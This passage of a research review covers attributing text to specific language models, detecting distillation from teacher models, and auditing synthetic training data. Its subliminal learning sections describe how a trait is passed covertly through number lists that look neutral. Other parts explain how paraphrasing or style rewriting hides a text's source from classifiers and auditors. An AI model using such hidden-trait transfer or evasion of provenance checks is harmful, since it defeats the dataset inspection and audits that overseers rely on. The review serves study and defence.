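An investigator usually doesn't know whether or how a text has been rewritten. Armstrong therefore left one kind of rewriting out of the training data at a time and tested the classifier on that kind. The classifier correctly classified 99.8% of paraphrases when trained without them, but only 83.4% of style-rewritten texts when trained without those. Training on some kinds of rewriting clearly helps with others, but how much is uncertain because all the rewriting came from the same experimental setup. Armstrong warns against assuming that the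 classifier would work on unfamiliar rewriting.

### Declining to answer

A classifier that can abstain might avoid naming the wrong model when given unfamiliar text. Armstrong tested this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples held back from training to set a minimum score that the true label reaches in about 95% of those examples. For a new text, the method returns every label that reaches the minimum. This set should contain the true label about 95% of the time if the new text comes from the same distribution as the held-back examples.

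The classifier had eight labels, one for each of the seven models and one for human writing. Armstrong counted the set as an answer if it contained exactly one label, and as an abstention if it contained none or several.

| Text | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Translated and back | 72% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Paraphrased | 6% | 0.3% | 94% |
| Rewritten in another style | 14% | 41% | 45% |

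The method worked as intended on paraphrases, in that it could no longer identify the model behind most of them but almost never gave a wrong answer. On texts rewritten in a different style, about three quarters of its answers were wrong. For one of the seven models, it gave a wrong answer for 86% of the texts.

The 95% guarantee doesn't cover rewritten text, which comes from a different distribution. Paraphrased texts resembled none of the known sources, so no label reached the minimum score. Changing the style apparently made many texts look like they came from a different known source. Some of these may have been labeled "human", since the rewriting imitated human reports. An investigator who sees one confident label can't tell whether the text's style was changed in this way.

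### Models missing from the list

Armstrong also tested whether a classifier could flag text from a model absent from its training data. When each of the seven models was left out in turn, the area under the curve ranged from 0.770 to 0.992, with an average of 0.926. At 0.770, a text from the left-out model would score as more familiar than a text from a known model almost a quarter of the time.

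The classifier achieved areas of 0.971 to 0.993 on five other models that weren't used to develop it, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and DeepSeek V4 Flash. These scores are much higher than the 0.69 that FLIPS achieved in its harder test. But scores varied widely among the original seven models, so good results on five new ones don't guarantee a good result on the next.

Attribution may fail even when the text is a whole book. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) collected 928 books, averaging about 59,000 words, that five models had written in six languages. Each classifier could reject a book if its confidence was too low. Leaving a model out of the training data generally hurt performance more than testing on unfamiliar genres.

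More training data didn't always help. In Italian, Chinese and English, one neural network handled models missing from its training data worse after training on 10 to 30 books per known model than after training on 1 to 5. Greco and colleagues suggest that it had become overconfident and attributed the missing models' books to models it had been trained on. A simpler classifier based on short sequences of words and characters improved with more data and gave the best results on missing models in five of the six languages.

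### Tasks that leave little choice

Attribution can also fail on text that nobody has altered. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on eight models' answers to general prompts, then tested it on five specific tasks. It identified the right model for 84.7% of explanations, 87.8% of creative pieces and 95.3% of arguments and advice. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the task was to rewrite a supplied passage, and to 39.4% when it was to combine four supplied notes into one text. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

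Both difficult tasks fix most of the content in advance, so the models make fewer choices. This is a serious limitation in practice, because people often use language models to polish their own drafts or summarise documents.

On the task with the notes, the classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only 6 of GPT-4.1's and 5 of Gemma 4's. However, it misidentified nearly 200 texts by the other models and may have attributed many of them to Claude or Llama, so these counts don't prove that Claude and Llama are easy to recognise on such tasks.

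Attribution also becomes less accurate when the classifier is tested on a language it wasn't trained on. After training on English answers, the classifier identified the right model for 34.8% of Persian answers and 39.0% of Chinese ones. It didn't use word counts, which would be almost useless across languages. In tests by Greco and colleagues, the classifiers that used word and character sequences or token-probability statistics scored close to zero for most language pairs. A neural network pretrained on many languages did much better, though its performance still depended on the pair.

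### Updates to the model

An update can make a model's reference answers outdated, but some updates change the answers much more than others. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish DeepSeek V4 Flash from its July update only 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could distinguish two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters 94.4% of the time. Reference answers from the old DeepSeek version would probably still identify the new one as DeepSeek, while those from the older Mistral release could be a poor guide to the newer one.

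Attribution loses little accuracy over time if the model stays the same, as Parikh showed by repeating the test on a later day. Changing the host doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy either, since the method identified all ten models when another host ran them.

A tester can keep using old references as long as the model hasn't changed, but needs a way to notice when it has. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts to an endpoint and checks whether the replies change over time. The paper also discusses B3IT, a method that looks for prompts on which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change the answer. Such monitoring can detect a change, but it can't show whether the developer updated the model or a reseller replaced it.

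### System prompts and earlier answers

Parikh's test with a friendly persona showed that hidden instructions can also make a model's answers differ from the references. Liu and colleagues say attribution from text is sensitive to the system prompt, the rest of the context and the sampling settings.

A model's context includes its own earlier answers. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were equal and each choice was made in a new conversation, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the letter named in the instruction 63% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna did so 84% of the time. That difference could help a tester tell them apart.

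When the models could see their previous choices, the difference almost disappeared. Five of the six, including Haiku and Luna, chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. They did so mainly by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. The sixth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, still chose the named letter 65% of the time.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which can change the biases in their output. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 for a number from 1 to 100 with its reasoning turned off, it answered 42 every time. With reasoning on, its answers to such requests were still biased but less concentrated.

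In Foster's experiments, reasoning had the opposite effect and made the choices more predictable. It also nearly removed a difference that had separated the models. When Nemotron had to answer immediately, 56% of its answers were a letter that should have come up 1% of the time. Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter whenever the probabilities were unequal, so the two were easy to tell apart. After reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 of their replies, and Nemotron did so in all but 46.

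Other studies show that the effect of reasoning depends on the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly four small models favoured an option because of its position. Reasoning made this bias between three and fifteen times as strong in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) gave models 448 problems that required random draws from a known distribution. Reasoning could improve the results somewhat, but no model's answers passed the paper's statistical test on more than 40% of the problems.

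These studies show that reference answers collected without reasoning can be a poor match for the same model's answers when it reasons. They measured biases rather than identification, so they don't show how much accuracy a tester would lose. The tester may not know that the model is reasoning. Bruckner had to exclude some endpoints because their providers ignored the request to turn reasoning off. Some leading chat models used about 40 to 60 tokens for each one-word answer without showing any reasoning, which suggests hidden computation. Where a provider reports token counts, a tester can use them to spot possible hidden reasoning.

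### Random numbers from a tool

A model that can get random numbers from a tool doesn't have to make them up. Foster gave the six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, which they could use to choose a letter. For example, a model told to choose J a quarter of the time could answer J whenever the number was below 0.25.

Across nine stated probabilities from 1% to 99%, the models' average error was 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points without the tool and 0.9 to 3.0 points with it. The errors with the tool were close to those of a perfect random process, which would average about 1.3 or 2.5 points, depending on how many choices a model made.

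Using a tool to sample answers removes the fingerprint, because two models that follow the stated probabilities give the same distribution of answers. Asking more questions or collecting new references wouldn't help. NumPrint asks for 294 numbers and tells the model not to use tools, but the tester may have no way to check that it obeyed.

The decision to use the tool can still differ between models. Foster also had them play a game in which the best strategy is to choose unpredictably. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of its decisions when one player's prizes were equally attractive, but in only 7% when one prize was two or four times as large as before. In those cases it mostly made predictable choices again. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the tool for nearly every decision. A tester who can see the tool calls could use this difference as a new clue, and one who can't could still look for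 the predictable choices.

### Edited text and text by several models

People often edit a model's text before they use it, and some documents contain passages from more than one model. In the closest test of such mixtures, Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite about a third of the sentences in each answer. Accuracy in identifying which of eight models wrote the original answer fell only from 81.4% to 77.9%. It was 71.9% when GPT-4o mini paraphrased the whole answer.

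This suggests that light editing leaves most of the signal intact. But the classifier appears to have been trained on answers altered in the same way, so an investigator who trains on unedited text could see a larger drop in accuracy. Modarres and colleagues also say that their tests don't cover the full range of human editing. A person may add facts, cut whole sections or introduce their own habits, while GPT-4o mini was told to preserve the meaning and length of each sentence.

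When several models contribute to a text, the right answer may be unclear. If one model drafts a report and another rewrites it, both are sources. Someone checking whether the report reuses a company's output may care about the first model, while someone checking which service a customer used last may care about the second. A classifier that returns a single name can't identify both. Testing each section of the report separately could help, but each test would have less text to analyze.

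### From captions to images

A model's habits can also disappear when its text is fed into another kind of system. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each write three captions per image for 10,000 images. A classifier identified which model wrote a caption 99.7% of the time.

Image generators then turned the captions into pictures, and another classifier was trained to tell which model had written the caption behind each picture. The best accuracy, with the generator FLUX.1-schnell, was 49.85%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The same type of classifier reached 76.7% at telling apart three collections of natural images, so it wasn't simply too weak for this kind of task.

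The captions differed in content. A language model that ranked them by detail put Gemini's first in 84% of cases. Claude often described the lighting, while Gemini often described the camera angle. But the image generator didn't reliably follow such details. One caption specified a high camera angle, but the picture showed the scene at eye level.

Tao and colleagues examined the text encoders, which turn a caption into numbers for an image generator, to find where the signal disappeared. A simple classifier given the output of two common encoders could still identify which language model wrote the caption 99.7% and 94.1% of the time. Most of the loss therefore happens later, when the generator produces the picture.

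Human volunteers also did worse on images. After studying 50 examples, they identified the source of 78.4% of captions but only 41.6% of images. But these results are for single images. The classifier still did better than chance, so a large collection of images made from one model's captions might reveal the source even though each one provides little evidence.

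## Do models trained on another model's text carry its marks?

A language model trained on another model's text picks up many of that model's habits, whereas an image generator loses most of the habits in the captions it receives. Developers use the term distillation for training one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. It is a cheap way to give a small model some of a large model's abilities. If the student inherits the teacher's fingerprint, an investigator may be able to identify the teacher.

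### Students of the same teacher

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. This lowered a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on responses from Llama's assistant version and the other on responses from Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

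In these experiments, the fine-tuning text affected the models' writing more than the choice of base model did. But Itzhak and colleagues found that biases in judgement depended mostly on the base model, so fine-tuning may pass on some habits more easily than others.

The 98.9% result shows only that students of different teachers write differently from each other. It doesn't show that each student writes like its teacher, because the classifier was trained on the students' own text. An investigator normally has labelled text from the possible teachers but not from their students, and so needs a method that learns from the teachers' text and still works on the students' text.

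### Which known model does a new one resemble?

Researchers can test this by leaving one model out of a classifier's training, as Sun and colleagues did with Grok, and seeing which known model the classifier attributes its responses to. Sun and colleagues also added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data, to their five chat models. The classifier attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's responses to Phi-4 when DeepSeek was left out, and 55.9% of ChatGPT's when ChatGPT was left out. When they left out Phi-4, it attributed most of Phi-4's responses to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

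Such a resemblance has no direction. It can't show whether Phi-4 learned from ChatGPT, ChatGPT learned from Phi-4, or both learned from similar text.

Ko and colleagues tested their method, ATLAS, on six public student models whose developers had named the teacher: two trained on text from GPT models, two on text from Claude and two on text from Gemini. For this test, ATLAS measured how much better each adapted language model predicted a student's text than the unadapted model did. It identified the right teacher family for all six students, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to that family. The two GPT students were built on different base models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so ATLAS wasn't just detecting a shared base.

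The researchers then tested recent models with no reported teacher. ATLAS matched 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude, as well as 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM-5.2's. It matched 90.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's texts to GPT. These shares are as high as those for the known students. Desai and colleagues' judges also mistook newer Kimi and GLM models for Claude.

ATLAS can also give the result that none of the three families helps to predict a text. It did so for 68.2% of the texts from Falcon 3 and 74.6% of those from Granite 3.0, neither of which has a reported teacher in these families. For the recent models, the figure was at most 0.4%. This low rate makes a chance resemblance less likely, but it doesn't prove distillation, because a model can also learn patterns in a chatbot's writing from web pages that contain the chatbot's text. More such pages were available for training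 newer models. Ko and colleagues therefore describe these results as resemblance.

### Sentence patterns and word overlap

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 to summarise documents, answer questions and follow instructions. The training text came from five possible teacher models: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B.

Measuring how similar a student model's answers were to each teacher's, using shared words or embeddings, failed to identify the teacher. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.52, where chance is 0.5. Answers to the same question share much of their vocabulary whoever wrote them.

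The second method was to measure perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Gemma's perplexity was much higher on some of its own student's summaries than on those of other teachers' students, although a teacher might be expected to predict its own student's writing especially well.

Sentence patterns worked better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers from the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech, then gave it the students' text. It named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

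Much of this advantage came from training a classifier rather than from the sentence patterns themselves. A classifier that counted sequences of one to four words reached 44% to 68%, and slightly outperformed the sentence-pattern classifier on the instruction task. Word choice therefore carries information about the teacher, even though measures of overall similarity don't show it. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so these figures may be a poor guide to modern student models.

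### Comparing a student with an earlier version

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the student model's probabilities instead of its text. A student should assign high probability to its teacher's writing, so an investigator could give it text from each candidate teacher and pick the teacher whose text it predicts best.

In practice this usually picks the wrong teacher, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Plain, repetitive answers can score well with a student that has never seen them. Rawat and colleagues correct for this with a reference model, ideally the student's own earlier version from before the distillation. For a candidate teacher *T*, the score is

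*f*(*T*) = ℓ<sub>R</sub> − ℓ<sub>S</sub>

where ℓ<sub>S</sub> is the student's average loss on the teacher's text and ℓ<sub>R</sub> is the reference model's. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A positive score means that the student predicts the text better than its earlier version did.

With some invented numbers, the correction works like this:

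| | Teacher A's text | Teacher B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Student's loss | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Earlier version's loss | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.30 |

B is the more likely teacher because only B's text became much easier to predict between the student's earlier version and the current one. The student predicts A's text better than B's, but so did its earlier version.

The researchers tested this by training four small base models, each with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on about 1,000 answers to mathematics problems by Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 resulting students that had improved at mathematics and added Gemma 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher. The test problems came from a different collection than the training problems.

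The score identified the right teacher for all 19 students, and did so again when the test prompts asked for code. The student's loss alone identified the right teacher for two of them, which is worse than guessing.

One Qwen2.5 student, saved after every 16 training examples, could be traced to the right teacher after only 32 examples. This held for all three teachers.

Rawat and colleagues then tested the score on seven public models trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Six came from DeepSeek, and the seventh, s1.1-32B, came from another group. The score correctly identified R1 from ten candidates every time, although the researchers didn't know the exact prompts or training settings.

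### Hidden reasoning and unfamiliar teachers

When the researchers scored only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method didn't pick R1 for any of its students. On one set of prompts, R1 wrote about 5,100 words per problem, and only about 280 of them were the final answer. Needing the reasoning is a serious limitation because some companies show customers only a summary of it, as OpenAI did with o1.

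Special instructions to the teacher also caused errors. When Llama 3.3 was told to write the training text in an unusual answer format, the method picked the right teacher for only two of four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers first, so that it would copy the format, raised this to three.

Rawat and colleagues decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher by measuring the top candidate's lead over the second. They accept the top candidate only if it comes first on two sets of prompts, with a lead significantly above a threshold on both.

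The test detected 13 of the 19 controlled students when the data used to set the threshold included other students of the same teacher. It produced no false detections after the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates. It detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven, because Llama left a much weaker signal.

The test was less reliable when the threshold was set using only students of other teachers. It then wrongly named another candidate for 5 of the 19 students when the true teacher was removed from the candidates. The size of the lead depends mainly on the teacher, so a threshold that suits a teacher with a weak signal can be too low for students of a teacher with a strong one. An investigator who suspects a new model may have no known students of that model to set the threshold with.

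### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the score to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview, came out in November 2024, and R1 came out between the two, in January 2025. With the earlier version as the reference, R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts. Because the dates fit and the earlier version is a good reference, this is reasonable evidence that R1's text influenced QwQ-32B.

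o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top for R1 itself. A second test supported a link to o1, which often uses unusual typographic characters. The test compares how well a model predicts o1's text with those characters intact and with each one replaced by a plain-text code. The gap should be larger the more a model has learned o1's characters. Four students that the researchers trained on o1's output had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073, and nine models with no expected link to o1 had gaps of at most 0.037. R1's gap was 0.937.

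That number depends heavily on the reference model. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was 0.83 when the reference was the old GPT-2 XL and 0.32 when it was GPT-OSS-20B. R1's reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model that may have been a poor stand-in for R1 before any distillation. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

The GPT-OSS results are the weakest. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest against GPT-2 XL, but both may have picked up patterns from o1, which OpenAI could have used to train GPT-OSS. The researchers call all three cases preliminary.

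### Students with further training

Developers often keep training a student model after distillation, and may never release the pre-distillation version. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed the attribution method SCOUT for this situation in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. It needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers.

SCOUT counts runs of three to five parts of speech, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with runs of four. It averages each candidate's counts into a profile and drops the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates. It then measures the distance δ<sub>i</sub> between the student's answer to prompt *i* and a candidate's profile.

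A candidate with an ordinary style will be fairly close to everyone, so SCOUT compares this distance with the other candidates' distances to the same profile. The score is

*Z* = average of (δ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>) / σ

where μ<sub>i</sub> is the other candidates' average distance on that prompt and σ is the spread of their distances across all prompts. The lowest score wins.

The researchers collected 12 public models that other groups had made by further training models DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. Ten of the 12 had received no more R1 text. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of everyday conversation prompts. It also correctly reported that the two original Qwen models, before DeepSeek trained them on R1's text, didn't match R1.

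Rawat and colleagues' method also picked R1 for all 12 on mathematics, but for none on one conversation set and four on the other. When the reference was the R1 student instead of the model before distillation, the method picked R1 for only three of the 12 on mathematics, because both versions already had R1's marks.

SCOUT still depends on having the right list of candidate teachers, and its accuracy fell sharply when the list included close relatives of the actual teacher. Further fine-tuning can also remove the evidence, so a negative result doesn't rule out that a developer used a teacher's text.

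### The access each method needs

These methods differ as much in what an investigator must have as in accuracy:

| Method | From the student | From each candidate teacher | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Text | Text from the same tasks | None |
| ATLAS, by Ko and colleagues | Text | A large collection of text from its family | An open model to adapt |
| Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | Text, including any reasoning | The same probabilities from an earlier version |
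| SCOUT | Text | Answers to the same prompts | None |

Rawat and colleagues' method needs probabilities from the student model. A model with public weights can supply them, but many paid services don't. Investigators can also use text-only methods on a closed chatbot, as long as they can prompt it.

Jang, Kim and colleagues describe another method, DLI, which tests a single suspected teacher. Its text-only version requires the tester to distil substitute students and train a separate model to judge the results. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the student's weights and the teacher's API to detect distillation in image models, in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*.

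### A preference hidden in numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that have no visible connection to the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which led to a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student could acquire its teacher's preference for a particular animal from text that didn't mention animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. For one version, they followed these steps:

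1. They told Qwen2.5 7B in its system prompt that it loved wolves, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B on those examples, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the copy for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

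The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

The effect depended on the size of the LoRA add-on that the researchers trained, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% had the same standard Qwen prompt in training and testing. When the test prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, the share fell to 19.9%. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at all.

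Nief and colleagues conclude that LoRA causes the effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), because they also found the effect when they trained all the weights of Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. LoRA therefore isn't always necessary, though it may matter more in some models than in others.

### How numbers can carry a preference

An instruction to love wolves changes the model's internal activations, which affect everything it writes, including which numbers it picks. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that much of this change amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations. A student model trained on the numbers learned a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference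 for wolves.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change *d*. Their outputs on any input then differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take its inner product with *d*:

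*d*<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖²

This quantity is never negative, so matching the teacher's numbers can't move the student away from the teacher's other traits along *d*, and usually moves it closer. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different initial weights, because its *J* is different.

Part of the signal is the same kind of number bias that identifies models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher's lists began with each number, then generated new lists by drawing every number independently at those rates. In Pythia models, these artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists did. In OLMo models, they passed on only 5% to 36% as much, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in those models.

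The signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a preference for owls changed the probability of each token in lists from a Qwen model. On average, five tokens per list accounted for about 67% of the total change.

### How much does a shared starting model matter?

The original experiments found no transfer between models with different initial weights. Tang and colleagues tested for such transfer with many pairs of Pythia models. Their control students learned from numbers written by an unbiased teacher. They counted how many of the other students favoured their teacher's animal more than every control student did.

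| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Their median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared start isn't necessary. But the typical gain is tiny, and the table's last column leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. The strongest results between different models tended to come from long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

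Sharing a starting model mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In that experiment, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some where the models differed in size or family. The probabilities can reveal a preference because a teacher with a preference for bears may give "bear" a slightly higher probability even when the text is about something else. A company that has bought only text from a rival's chatbot doesn't have those probabilities.

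### Why this doesn't identify the teacher

Subliminal learning shows that neutral-looking data can contain information about the model that wrote it, and that removing every mention of a trait may not remove the trait's influence. Someone reading the dataset to check it could miss this.

These experiments still don't provide a method of attribution. The researchers gave the teacher a known preference and compared the student with a suitable control. An investigator who finds a chatbot with a preference for wolves doesn't know whether the preference came from a teacher, ordinary web text or the developer's choices. Many possible teachers could also share it.

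The student may show a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that traits related to the teacher's often strengthened more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. Finding no transferred trait would be just as hard to interpret, because the effect is weakest between unrelated models, and a company that trains on a competitor's text usually starts from its own model.

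## Could attribution support an audit of synthetic training data?

An auditor of synthetic data might want to know which model generated a dataset, how much of a mixed dataset came from one model, or whether a developer trained a model on another model's outputs. These questions require different evidence, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

### What the auditor must have

To name the model that wrote a dataset, an auditor needs the dataset and reference text from every model that might have written it, preferably in reply to similar prompts. Thousands of passages give far more evidence than one, but they can still point to the wrong model. An unusual prompt, or a quality filter that removed some of the answers, may make the whole dataset look more like another model's work.

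To measure how much of a mixed dataset came from model X, the auditor also needs to know how often the classifier correctly labels X's text and how often it wrongly attributes other text to X. Both rates have to come from tests on text like that in the dataset, including human writing if the dataset contains any.

An auditor can test whether a developer trained a model on X's outputs without seeing the training data, which the developer may refuse to share. The auditor needs access to the suspected model, along with text from X and from other possible teachers. Rawat and colleagues' method also requires the suspected model's token probabilities, an earlier version of that model and the teachers' full reasoning. X's owner has X's reasoning, but an independent auditor often won't have it.

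Finding text from model X in a company's files doesn't prove that the company trained a model on it. A model can also pick up X's biases from web pages, even if the company has no such files.

### Estimating a share with an imperfect classifier

Suppose a classifier decides whether X wrote each passage in a dataset. The share it flags isn't exactly the share X wrote, because it misses some of X's passages and wrongly flags some of the others. Let *s* be the true share, *h* the hit rate (the share of X's passages that the classifier flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of other passages that it flags). The flagged share is then

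*hs* + *f*(1 − *s*)

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

This example uses the 98.7% accuracy of Armstrong's word-count classifier on unaltered passages as the hit rate and assumes a false-positive rate of 1%. If X wrote 30% of the dataset, the classifier would flag 0.987 × 30% + 0.01 × 70% = 30.3% of the passages, and the formula would correctly give (30.3 − 1)/(98.7 − 1) = 30%.

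Now suppose the producer paraphrased X's passages without telling anyone. The hit rate on paraphrases was 53.1%, so the classifier flags only 16.6% of the dataset. An auditor who still assumes a hit rate of 98.7% will report a share of (16.6 − 1)/97.7 = 16%, about half the true figure, and will be unable to detect the error from the calculation.

An auditor who knows about the paraphrasing and uses the right hit rate gets 30% again. With a random sample of 1,000 passages, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points for the unaltered dataset and 4.4 for the paraphrased one. A larger sample would reduce these margins but wouldn't correct the error caused by using the wrong hit rate. If the auditor can't tell whether the producer paraphrased the text, the best estimate is a range from 16% to 30%.

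The false-positive rate matters most when the true share is small. If the false-positive rate is 3% instead of the assumed 1%, a dataset with no text from X will appear to contain about 2%. In a dataset of a million passages, about 20,000 would be wrongly attributed to X.

The estimate is unstable when a model closely related to X wrote the rest of the dataset. If the classifier flags 60% of X's passages and 50% of the other model's, *h* − *f* is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

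### An audit of fine-tuning data

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a related audit, which uses only a model's answers to check whether its developer fine-tuned it on a particular owner's dataset. In the main example, an online clinic suspects that a developer used the clinic's conversations with patients, while the developer claims to have used only conversations that ChatGPT wrote.

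The usual test checks whether the model predicts the owner's records unexpectedly well. Its scores wrongly suggested that the model had trained on ChatGPT's conversations instead of the clinic's. Huang and colleagues think this happened because ChatGPT's text is simpler and so easier to predict.

Their own audit has three steps:

1. They send the model neutral prompts, such as a blank message, and collect its replies. They then slightly alter the replies, turn them into new prompts and repeat the process. Prompting with the clinic's own questions could make an innocent model's answers look like the clinic's.
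2. They compare 2,000 of the model's replies with 2,000 passages from the owner's dataset.
3. They repeat the comparison on many random resamples of both sets. They report that the developer used the dataset only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the similarity is above 0.5.

The similarity score is

*m* / exp(*kγ*)

where *m* measures how similar the two sets are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and *k* is a constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence *γ* measures how differently the two sets overuse words, compared with ordinary language. Text on the same subject therefore scores lower if its vocabulary is different.

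In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on paraphrases of the clinic's conversations and compared its replies with other conversations from the same clinic. The similarity in meaning was 0.725 and the divisor was 1.082, giving a score of 0.670. For ChatGPT's conversations, the score was 0.469/1.050 = 0.447. The higher score pointed to the clinic, even though the model had not been trained on the clinic conversations used for the comparison.

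The full experiment covered three models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, two medical datasets and one dataset of court judgments. The researchers also tried to hide the source by paraphrasing the data or by distilling the fine-tuned model into another one. The owner's data scored between 0.53 and 0.89 in every case, and the unrelated datasets scored between 0.30 and 0.48. On average across a range of thresholds, the audit detected 95.62% of real uses and raised false alarms in 4.38% of the other cases. It also worked on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that the researchers had fine-tuned on 3,000 medical examples, where the owner's data scored above 0.76 and unrelated data scored about 0.42.

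These results may be too optimistic for an audit of synthetic data. The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold after seeing the scores on these same datasets. The comparison sets were also fairly easy to distinguish. One test compared court judgments from Delaware and Arizona, and the states' names were among the most distinctive words. Two chatbots' answers to the same prompts would differ much less.

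An auditor could use X's outputs as the owner's dataset, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Their study shows that a model's answers can reveal where its fine-tuning data came from, at least when the possible sources are quite different.

### Does the source show which data to train on?

Repeatedly training models on their own output can make them worse, so some developers may want to trace synthetic text. Armstrong tested whether information about the source of text helps in choosing which text to keep.

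The experiment began with Qwen2.5 3B. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote 160 texts about financial risk, and Armstrong retrained it on 80 of them. One selection rule kept the texts that were hardest for a source classifier to assign to a single known source. Another kept the texts that a separate model predicted most easily, and a third chose at random.

Armstrong measured the damage by computing each retrained model's perplexity on 200 human-written paragraphs. Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round with the source rule, 7.54 with the predictability rule and 7.39 with random selection. The difference between the source and predictability rules could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.746), although the two rules selected largely different texts.

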